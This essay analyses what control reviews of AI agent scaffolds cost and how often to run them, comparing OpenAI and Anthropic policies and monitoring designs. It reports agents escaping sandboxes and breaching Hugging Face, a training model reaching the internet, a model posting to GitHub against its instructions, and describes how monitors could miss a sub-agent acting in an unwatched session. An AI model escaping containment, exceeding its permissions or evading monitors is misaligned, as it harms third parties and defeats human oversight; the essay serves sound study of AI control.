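# What it costs to run a control review on every agent scaffold release

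## Agent scaffolds, control reviews and the costs of a review

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a web browser. The model by itself only turns input into output. The software around it, which engineers call the agent scaffold or sometimes the harness, lets it act. The scaffold consists of the prompts that instruct the model, the tools it can call, the memory it keeps, the permissions that limit it, and any sub-agents, which are further models that take over part of the work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines scaffolding more loosely, as additional software that helps AI models perform certain tasks, but it also includes tools, memory and the code that joins them to the model.

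A developer can change a scaffold without retraining the model, sometimes by editing one line of a configuration file. Checking that the new version is safe takes much longer. The most demanding safety check is the control review, which tests whether an agent's safeguards would work even if the model were acting against its developer. How often a developer can run one depends on what the scaffold contains and what the reviewers have to examine.

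### What a scaffold contains

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads code repositories, runs commands and works with development tools. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company sets it up for its own staff. A sandbox, or closed-off working area on the computer, determines where Codex can write, whether it can reach the network and which paths stay protected. Codex needs approval to act outside the sandbox, which the user can give once or, for that type of action, for the whole session. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Shell commands have similar rules. Codex can view proposed code changes on GitHub without asking, while administrators can block dangerous commands or require approval for them.

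When Auto-review is switched on, Codex sends each request to cross the sandbox boundary, along with the recent context, to a second model that acts as a sub-agent. This model can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. Other requests stop for review.

A new release of a scaffold like this could bring any of the following:

- a reworded prompt, for instance one that tells the agent to settle small questions without checking back;
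- a new tool, such as a connection to the company's chat system;
- a wider permission, which might be one more writable folder or a web domain moved from the blocked list to the allowed list;
- a new sub-agent, as when a team first turns on Auto-review;
- a different memory rule, so that an agent that used to start each session afresh now keeps notes from the last one.

The length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Turning on Auto-review takes one line of configuration but moves some approvals from a person to a model. There may also be more than one scaffold to review. OpenAI enforces some requirements that users cannot override, but it also tests different configurations by team, user group or environment, so several versions can be in use on the same day.

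### What a control review tests

A control review addresses the danger of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer does not share while appearing to cooperate. Reviewers assume that the model is scheming, whether or not they believe it is, and test whether the safeguards would still prevent serious harm.

The word "control" also has a wider meaning. Bengio and colleagues define it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting the system when it acts in unwanted ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it in engineering terms as mechanisms that keep a running system on course despite disturbances. A control review treats the model itself as the possible disturbance.

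A control review differs from two more familiar kinds of test. A capability test measures what an agent can do, such as how hard a programming task it can finish. An alignment test measures what the agent tends to do with its abilities, particularly whether it uses them in ways that conflict with its developer's intentions. A model that does badly on an alignment test may still be safe to run inside a scaffold with very narrow permissions. If a model's perfect alignment results turn out to be misleading, its scaffold may be unable to stop any of the harm it tries to do.

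OpenAI announced an arrangement in late 2026 that includes both kinds of question. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluator Apollo Research will examine whether selected OpenAI models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", and whether the company's existing safeguards would detect it if they did. The second is a control question, and it has an answer even if none of the models ever schemes.

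*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that models can now often detect when someone is testing them, so a model may behave well in an alignment test only because it has detected the test. A control review relies less on the model behaving naturally and more on the red team, the people or models who look for failures in the safeguards. If the red team is much less able than the model it stands in for, the safeguards can pass the review and fail in use, so the job requires people with scarce skills, strong models or both. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continuously trying to get out of its closed research environment, to test whether the containment holds.

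A scaffold that prevented the agent from doing anything would pass every control review. The review therefore has to report usefulness alongside its verdict, measured by how much wanted work the agent completes, and how fast, with the safeguards switched on. Bengio and colleagues note that sandboxing limits the harm an agent can do and, for the same reason, some of the tasks it can accomplish. The safety-usefulness tradeoff is the choice of how much usefulness to give up for a given reduction in risk.

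### One-off costs, costs per release and running costs

Some of the spending comes before the first review. The red team needs a test environment that resembles the places where the agent will work, with realistic code, tools and accounts, and that environment needs its own safeguards. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that evaluators sometimes relax safeguards deliberately to observe behaviour the safeguards would suppress, and that the resulting harm can reach organisations that neither train, evaluate nor host the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Lu's proposed designs include an independent verifier and a coordinated shutdown, which also take work to build. Since the break-in, OpenAI has restructured its research systems around restricted sandboxes, virtual machines that isolate the work from the underlying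 computer, and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

The location of a safeguard partly determines whether a cost of this sort stays one-off. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any model job on the company's research infrastructure. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that OpenAI put the stopping mechanism in the inference layer, the software that runs the models, because that layer has a small number of uniform code paths, while individual research workloads change too often to hold critical protections. The same reasoning should apply to scaffolds. A safeguard outside the scaffold can survive many releases with little rechecking, whereas one that depends on a prompt's wording is open to doubt each time someone edits the prompt.

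Labour is the most visible cost of reviewing a release. The review takes up the time of the red team and of the developer's own staff, who have to explain the system. The access that OpenAI promised its outside assessors gives an idea of the work involved. According to ITPro, it ranges from source code and monitoring systems to discussions with the engineers responsible. Someone also has to write up the result. OpenAI requires an approved safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in its setting, for every research workload that runs an agent. The review also needs computing power to run the agent through many tasks, together with its monitors and any red-team models. Finally, a finished version has to wait until it passes the release gate, the check required before it reaches users. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow the pace of model releases.

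Once the scaffold is in use, monitors consume computing power and may slow the agent down. Restricted permissions limit the files, networks, credentials and commands an agent can use without approval, so it has to ask a person or do without some ways of solving the task. The safeguards also block some harmless actions, which wastes work.

Over a year the three groups add up as follows:

*yearly cost = fixed cost + releases × (labour + compute + delay) + usefulness lost in operation*

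The fixed cost is one year's share of the cost of the test environments and their safeguards, including upkeep. "Releases" counts only the scaffold versions that the developer reviews that year. Labour is the time that the red team and its support staff spend on one review, and compute is the processing that the review uses. Delay is the value of what the new version would have done during the wait. The last term is the work that the agent would have completed without the safeguards, minus the work that it completes with them.

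As an invented example, suppose the fixed cost is 100, each review costs 5, and the lost usefulness is 200. If a team reviews ten releases a year, the total cost is 350, of which the reviews account for 50. If it reviews a release every week, the total rises to 560, and the reviews account for 260, nearly half. The fixed cost and the lost usefulness are the same in both cases, so a developer deciding whether to review one more release should look at the cost of a single review.

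Safeguards make an agent less useful whether or not anyone reviews them. A developer who skips every review still has a less useful agent, and doesn't learn whether the safeguards work. A review can even make the agent more useful, if the red team finds that a restriction adds nothing to safety and the developer lifts it.

The formula is crude. It assigns the same cost to reviewing a reworded prompt as to reviewing a new tool. It leaves out queues, though a team that ships weekly and takes two weeks over each review will either run reviews in parallel or fall behind. It also requires every cost to be in one currency, but delay is a real cost that is hard to price because no invoice records it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that when OpenAI withdrew an experimental model from its own staff in 2026, an employee who posts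 as Roon wrote that this came "at expense to internal acceleration".

### Checking before an action and checking after it

The size of the running cost depends heavily on when the monitoring happens. Synchronous monitoring checks an action before it runs, so the agent waits for the verdict. Asynchronous monitoring checks actions after they have run. Codex is monitored in both ways. Auto-review is synchronous because the request to leave the sandbox goes to the second model before the action runs. OpenAI's use of the logs is asynchronous. When security software raises an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent reads the original request, the tool activity and the approval decisions, then passes its analysis to the security team.

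Synchronous checks slow a task down because agents act in sequence, and each step may depend on the one before. If a hypothetical agent takes 300 actions and each check lasts four seconds, the task takes 20 minutes longer. If a check needs a human verdict, the agent has to wait until someone is available to give it.

How much added delay matters depends on the agent's work. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), slow execution was a critical blocker for 14.8% of deployed agents and a marginal issue for 59.3%. The complaints in interviews came from teams building voice agents, which have to keep up with human conversation. A coding agent that works in the background can tolerate more delay. However, the survey measured slowness in general, and users who tolerate an agent's speed today might not if a check ran before every action.

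Asynchronous monitoring lets the agent continue without waiting for review, but the developer can't be certain that a bad action will be stopped before it takes effect. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is fast for human oversight, but an agent can do a lot in 18 minutes.

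Whether late detection is good enough depends on how quickly the harm occurs. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face intrusion through its newer monitors. According to Business Today, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. A late check would have left time to act in that case. The test was favourable, however, because OpenAI already knew about the incident. A deleted database or a leaked password would not leave 30 hours to respond.

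Control Room falls between the two. It is synchronous in principle, because the inference engine checks whether a job still has authorisation each time the job requests model output. Raj explains that the volume of requests is so large that OpenAI stores and reuses recent results of these checks, so a job can continue for up to 35 seconds after someone orders it to stop. OpenAI accepted this gap in exchange for speed and says it is working to close it. But it chose to have model output stop if Control Room itself goes down, so an outage also halts legitimate research.

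The 35 seconds start only when the order to stop is given. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a person or system must first detect a problem and decide to intervene. If detection took as long as it did in September, the 35 seconds would be the smallest part of the delay. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how many false alerts have led to interventions, so outsiders cannot tell how much harmless work the system interrupts.

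### Why internal use counts as deployment

A control review just before an agent goes on sale is too late, because the developer's employees have by then been using the agent for real work. Bengio and colleagues count a system as deployed when its developer puts it into use internally, as well as when customers get it. OpenAI similarly separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next.

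Internal agents also tend to have broad access. OpenAI's employees can connect models to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of the company's account in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* a figure from OpenAI's own data, which nobody outside the company has confirmed, but even a much lower share would mean that a large part of the staff uses agents.

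Harm at this stage can reach beyond the company. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* recounts that the experimental model OpenAI withdrew had found a way to post on public GitHub repositories, although its instructions were to use only Slack. Agents inside an AI company also help to build its next models, which creates a less visible danger. Transformer's article describes how a capable model could distort experiments or hide inconvenient results in this work, where the right answer is unknown and small acts of sabotage are hard to catch.

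State law has started to treat internal use the same way. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to review whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively in-house. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, quoted in Transformer, objects that the laws set no minimum standard for the safety practices themselves.

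The yearly cost therefore has to include releases that only employees see. A team may well try several of these for each one that reaches the public, and each runs with whatever access the staff have given it.

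## Three positions on how often to review a scaffold

A team that changes its scaffold every week has to decide which changes need a control review. Some people would review every release. Others would wait for a fixed date or a material change, meaning one large enough under a policy or law to require a new or updated risk assessment. A third group would ship without a review and rely on automated checks while the agent works. A developer can combine these approaches, as OpenAI does, so the dispute is mostly about which one should apply to an ordinary weekly release.

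### Review every release

A control review tests one configuration of model, tools, permissions, prompts and monitors. If the team then changes the tools, the verdict describes a system they no longer run. The engineers may have good grounds to expect the new version to be as safe as the old one, but they ran the review so that they wouldn't have to rely on predictions like this.

This argument is stronger for a model assumed to be scheming than for ordinary software, because a scheming model would use any gap it found, including one an engineer opened by accident with an edit that seemed too minor to mention. Suppose a team lets its agent write to one more folder, and an old maintenance script runs every file in that folder each night with an administrator's credentials. The agent can now run commands as an administrator. Nobody on the team remembers the script, so nobody considers the extra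 folder a large change. A red team that attacked the new version might find the gap.

OpenAI concedes part of this argument in its own policies. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm, treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because scaffolds and other ways of drawing out those abilities keep improving. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) repeats the point. An agent can therefore become more capable in a new scaffold while the model stays the same. A review of the old scaffold would have tested the safeguards against a less capable agent than the one now in use.

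Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commits in its main safety policies to a control review of every scaffold release. The closest practice is the staged safety review that OpenAI described in November 2026. A model must pass a review before employees can use it, and another before outside users can. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards, and judges whether the protections together are enough for the model's capabilities and access. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that recommends safeguards, may review the result.

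OpenAI examines the scaffold as part of its review because the question covers what the model can reach. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. Once employees have the model, IT之家 reports, OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring, and watches above all for agents that bypass security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. A later scaffold release could make any of these easier. But the review is triggered by a move between stages, so an agent that employees already use could gain a new tool without triggering another review under this rule.

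OpenAI has taken a stricter line on training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The company treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, says that people cannot proceed with their workloads until the training runs meet the new requirements. A frontier training run is so large and expensive that the documentation adds comparatively little to its cost, but the same documentation for a one-line scaffold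 edit could cost many times more than the edit itself.

The Preparedness Framework does apply one security rule to every change. For its more dangerous models, OpenAI requires formal change management, under which staff must authorise, document, test and approve every modification to systems, applications and infrastructure before it goes live, and must be able to reverse it. Changes to critical infrastructure need approval from more than one person. The tests needn't include an attack by a hostile model, but a developer could add a control review to this existing approval step if the review were cheap enough.

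A full control review of every scaffold release probably isn't feasible at present, and reviewing too often can lower the quality of the reviews. Anthropic (2026) gives an example in the public history of its safety policy. In 2024, the policy required evaluations every three months. One round finished three days late because the teams were improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities, so Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. These were capability tests of models, not control reviews of scaffolds, and three days is a small overrun. But if three months was tight for that work, a red team with a week per release would have to do a much smaller review or automate most of it.

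A passed review also proves less than the argument for per-release review suggests, even about the exact configuration the red team tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. Those evaluations will protect every later release, as an advocate of per-release review can point out, but the company learned what to test for by letting people use the model.

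It is also hard to say what counts as a release. Codex users can set some permissions themselves, and a company that builds its own agent on a developer's model writes the whole scaffold. The developer's red team never sees most of these configurations.

### Review on a material change or at fixed intervals

Scaffold edits vary greatly in how much they could matter, and red-team time is scarce. Advocates of trigger-based review would spend that time on the edits most likely to matter and then examine the whole system at set dates. Because the periodic examination covers all the edits together, it can reveal dangerous combinations that per-release review may miss. For example, a reviewer who sees one edit a week may approve a new folder in March and a new script in June without noticing that the two are dangerous together.

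Both companies have also made the economic case. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so that most deployments need little new stress-testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, notes that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of writing a new one for each release.

How often a scaffold is reviewed then depends on the triggers. The Frontier Governance Framework explains how OpenAI meets the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). For models under the EU Act, OpenAI commits to updating its Model Report, the record of its risk assessment and safeguards, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for calling the risks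 acceptable. The framework gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a use of the model or an integration into OpenAI's systems that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

Under the framework, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models, but this doesn't guarantee a reassessment. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The first exemption matters most for scaffolds, because wider permissions change what an agent can reach but may leave the underlying model's capabilities unchanged. A team could widen permissions for months and still not have to update the report at the six-monthly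 date, unless someone had judged in the meantime that the integrations materially raised the risk.

OpenAI may also run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. These help it decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. A scaffold change would probably fit most naturally into these evaluations, but OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them.

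For California, the framework is the document that SB 53 requires, and OpenAI's reports on its models serve as the Act's transparency reports. OpenAI assesses the framework at least once a year but gives no separate list for California of changes that would reopen a model's risk assessment. The Act's duty to review safeguards before extensive internal use seems to apply to the decision to adopt a model, so an edit to the scaffold six weeks later would not obviously trigger the duty again.

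OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold of dangerous capability, if an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address its risks. Two of its examples come close to describing scaffold releases. One is an agentic system that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only employees use it. The other is a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as "significant new features", if the change makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". When it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

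The same edit can make a Safeguards Report inapplicable for one deployment but not for another, depending on which claims the report relies on. OpenAI lists several claims that could support the conclusion that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. If the report relies on the claim that restricted permissions and system design deny the model the means to cause such harm, a wider permission removes a premise. If it relies on the claim that the model follows its instructions and that these rule out the dangerous paths, a reworded prompt could be enough to undermine it. If it relies only on the model's good values, neither edit affects the argument, though the wider permission would increase the damage if the argument were wrong.

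The framework suggests testing the claim that oversight is reliable with something close to a control review. Red-teamers train a deliberately hostile agent, or pretend to be one, and the monitors have to detect a high proportion of its harmful behaviour. OpenAI presents this as an illustration and doesn't promise to do it for every launch. The triggers may also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

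Anthropic relies more on a fixed schedule. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and states that it will not publish one with each new model. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or of automated research. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, also dropped an earlier pledge to pause. However, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused general release of new advanced models that November.

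Those triggers are about models, so most scaffold changes come under a looser rule. Anthropic commits to either keeping the safeguards described in a Risk Report or tracking noteworthy changes and reporting them, generally in the next Risk Report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Some of these safeguards are part of the scaffold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from internal use is likely to be mitigated, and it lists sandboxing and blocking classifiers among the safeguards. A release that loosened the sandbox would weaken that argument, and the public might not learn of the change until months later.

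One scaffold change could have a larger effect. The next Risk Report covers an internal model if Anthropic is deploying it for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which is one of several grounds for inclusion. A scaffold that turned a research assistant into an unsupervised researcher could bring the model into the report on that ground without any change to the model itself.

The table applies the triggers to three ordinary scaffold changes. The answers are inferences from the wording, because none of these policies names a scaffold release as a trigger.

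| Policy or law | New tool | Wider permission | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Counts if the integration materially increases risk | Counts if it amounts to a new use or integration that materially increases risk | Very unlikely to count |
| SB 53, as OpenAI applies it | No specific trigger; OpenAI may run a lighter evaluation | No specific trigger; OpenAI may run a lighter evaluation | No specific trigger |
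| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Counts if it is a significant feature that makes earlier reports inapplicable | Counts if the safeguards argument depends on the old limit | Counts only if the argument depends on the old instructions |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No immediate analysis; reported later if it is a noteworthy change to safeguards | No immediate analysis; reported later if noteworthy | Almost never counts |

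Nearly every answer in favour of review is conditional, and someone has to decide whether the condition is met before any review takes place. A developer needs some of the knowledge the review would produce to judge whether a new tool materially increases risk. The team making that judgement may also want to ship. Anthropic has described a similar problem with models. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the central principle is trust, because Anthropic relies on flexible arguments and can change the policy at any time.

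Small changes can also add up. Ten folder permissions, each too minor to trigger a review, may together give an agent access to most of a company's file system. Reviewing at a fixed interval is meant to catch this, but it is slow. If a gap is equally likely to open at any point in a six-month interval, it will stay open for three months on average before the next review, and a team that ships weekly will put out about 13 more releases in that time.

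### Ship quickly and check the agent while it runs

Auto-review in Codex is a clear example of runtime checking because it judges requests from any version of the scaffold. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar auto mode. A team that trusts such checks can put a prompt change into use within hours.

The best argument for this approach is coverage. Runtime checks apply from the first minute of a release and can include configurations that users put together themselves, which no red team has seen. They also monitor the agent on real work, whereas a reviewer has to guess which tasks will bring out a failure. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that good reviewers sometimes guess wrong. OpenAI also writes that system-level measures such as monitoring after deployment may be the best way to address harmful manipulation, for example political influence operations,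 because evaluations before deployment are poorly suited to it.

The checks have also become more elaborate. Business Today describes three layers at OpenAI. Probes scan the model's internal activity for patterns, reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read a full transcript to decide whether a person should step in. The system covers internal use of Codex, frontier training runs and evaluations. OpenAI says it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

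No company recommends this on its own. OpenAI combines it with the stage reviews, and says it uses several layers of protection to depend less on any single one. But no review is due within a stage, so catching a bad scaffold release there depends mainly on the runtime checks.

But a control review exists largely to find out whether those checks work. If a monitor has raised no alarm for a month, there may have been nothing to find, or the monitor may have missed something, and the logs look the same in both cases. The only way to tell them apart is to attack the system deliberately. A scaffold release can also damage the monitoring. If a new sub-agent does part of the work in a separate session and the monitor reads only the main transcript, the agent can act in that session unobserved while the monitor keeps approving the main transcript.

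OpenAI's risk tiers include models that can defeat monitoring. A model in the middle tier for loss of control can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. In the top tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. During training and before deployment, it also measures what it calls monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect a model's mistakes and unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. This measurement helps, but it is a form of review, so a developer that skipped reviews would not have it.

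### Karnofsky's argument for early release

Holden Karnofsky's argument in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) bears on all three positions. Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, later led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy. He observes that older industries manage risk with mature tools. Nuclear regulators estimate the probability of specific accidents, and drug regulators require trials with outcomes defined in advance. AI's risks are much broader and vaguer, and some of the necessary evidence may not exist until dangerous systems do. Reaching the same maturity through research alone could take decades.

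He therefore proposes that companies develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, noticing what goes wrong, and improving it. He compares AI companies' early policies to a minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that people can try. He accepts that these policies will often lack full explanation and justification. He suggests that critics might do better to ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them.

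Karnofsky was writing about company policies, well before the agents of 2026, and did not discuss how often to review a scaffold. Applied to scaffolds, his argument supports starting with a rough control review now rather than waiting for a rigorous one. It gives much less support to shipping without any review, since a team that never tests its safeguards learns little it can use to improve them. The argument also works best for failures a developer can recover and learn from, such as a needless block or a leaked test file, because iteration is poorly suited to failures that can't be undone.

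His later views point in the same direction. In a 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from the spirit of hard commitments, and pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. OpenAI has since made a similar case about public policy in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), which asks governments to establish safeguards on which there is consensus now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow.

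### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute comes down to whether one more review is worth its price. In rough terms, it is worth running when

*chance that the change opens a gap × chance that the review finds it × loss avoided by finding it early > cost of the review, including delay*

The invented review in the earlier example cost 5. If it finds half of all gaps, and finding one early avoids a loss of 1,000, the review is worth running once the chance of a gap exceeds 1 in 100. Adding a tool might well exceed that threshold but correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt would not, which is the reasoning behind material-change triggers. If runtime checks would catch most of the trouble anyway, so that an early find avoids a loss of only 100, the chance has to exceed 1 in 10, and few releases will qualify. Someone who fears a catastrophe will put the loss far above 1,000 and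 review almost everything.

The most important factual question is therefore how much a scaffold change alters risk. Advocates of per-release review believe that dangerous changes are fairly common and hard to recognise from the outside. If developers could reliably sort edits by type, the case for reviewing every release would be much weaker.

The cost of a review matters nearly as much, and it could fall. If automated red teams cut the example's cost from 5 to 0.5, the break-even chance would drop to 1 in 1,000. OpenAI has already moved its capability tests in this direction. Its Preparedness Framework uses automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent deployments, along with occasional deeper studies by experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted in April 2025 that the change followed reports of much shorter safety reviews. It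 quoted Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness, as saying that automation struck "a good balance". Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the saving came from efficiency and how much from testing less.

Runtime checks also slow the agent and sometimes stop harmless work. If they stop very little of it, a developer can leave them on everywhere and review less often. If they stop a lot, it may be worth spending more on reviews to find out which restrictions the team can safely lift.

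People also disagree about how much delay is tolerable, which depends on the release. A new feature can often wait two weeks, but delaying a security fix leaves the unsafe version running. A rule requiring review of every release would need an emergency route for such fixes, and engineers under pressure would be tempted to use it for other releases.

Scaffold teams may not comply with a demanding review requirement. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one justification for the rewritten policy is that the old version gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Scaffold teams could respond similarly by splitting a large change into several small ones, describing a new tool as a configuration setting, or saving up edits for one hurried review. A lighter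 requirement avoids some of this, but it also gives a team more room to decide that its own change doesn't count. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found a few instances in which it had not met the full letter of its requirements. It judged that these posed minimal risk, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better way to track compliance.

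## How much a scaffold change can invalidate an earlier review

A scaffold edit could make an earlier review's verdict wrong by making the agent more capable, changing its behavior or weakening a safeguard. Developers and researchers have seen all three happen without a change to the model. But most of their measurements come from product testing, so they are weak evidence of how often an edit would overturn a control review.

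### One model with two scores

On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scaffolds differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model writes visible notes and decides what to keep in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by replacing older material with a summary (compaction).

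The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, which determine how much the model thinks before it acts. The gap is wider when both scaffolds use the "high" setting, with Astra scoring 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Even with the setting at "none", Astra scores 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

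OpenAI had already seen the effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

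A gain this large would put an earlier review out of date, even though neither setting gives the agent a new tool or permission and a developer could easily treat the change as a matter of efficiency. The change could also affect monitoring. ARC Prize can read the notes Astra keeps in the Standard harness but can't see the reasoning the Provider Adapter preserves, though OpenAI may be able to. An outside company whose monitor relied on the notes would lose some of its evidence.

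On the games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it was also about 3.66 times as fast with the Provider Adapter. When a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet in September, 18 minutes passed before a person began looking at the alert. If an agent sped up by this factor in ordinary work, it would do in 18 minutes what used to take it 66. Asynchronous monitoring that was quick enough for the old scaffold might then be too slow for the new one.

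ARC Prize deliberately keeps its Standard harness minimal, and few developers would sell a product with so little memory. The 37-point gap therefore indicates how much a scaffold can matter, but an ordinary release will usually change performance much less. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured ordinary releases in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. They ran 35 successive versions of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, with the same model on the same 50 programming tasks, twice per task. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% across versions, with no significant upward trend.

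Chance could account for much of the 16-point range. The two runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, and by a rough calculation, chance variation of that size would spread 35 identical releases over about 10 percentage points. The researchers therefore claim too much when they cite the runs' similar results as evidence that the scaffold caused these swings.

The changes in how the agent worked are clearer. One version, released a day after its predecessor, also solved 26% of tasks but made 45% more tool calls and used 52% more tokens, the units of text a model processes. It would have looked noticeably busier to a monitor. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the scaffold presents tool results to the model, and both edits passed every automated test.

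### Three edits that made Claude Code worse

In March and April 2026, Anthropic shipped three changes to Claude Code that led users to complain that the model had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to the software around the model.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at the higher setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss of intelligence. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt worse, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

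On March 26, Anthropic changed how the scaffold handles context, the material available to the model. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the scaffold was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Because of a bug, it deleted that reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working without the record of why it had chosen its course, and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug stayed live for 15 days. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product had all missed it. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for the engineers to reproduce.

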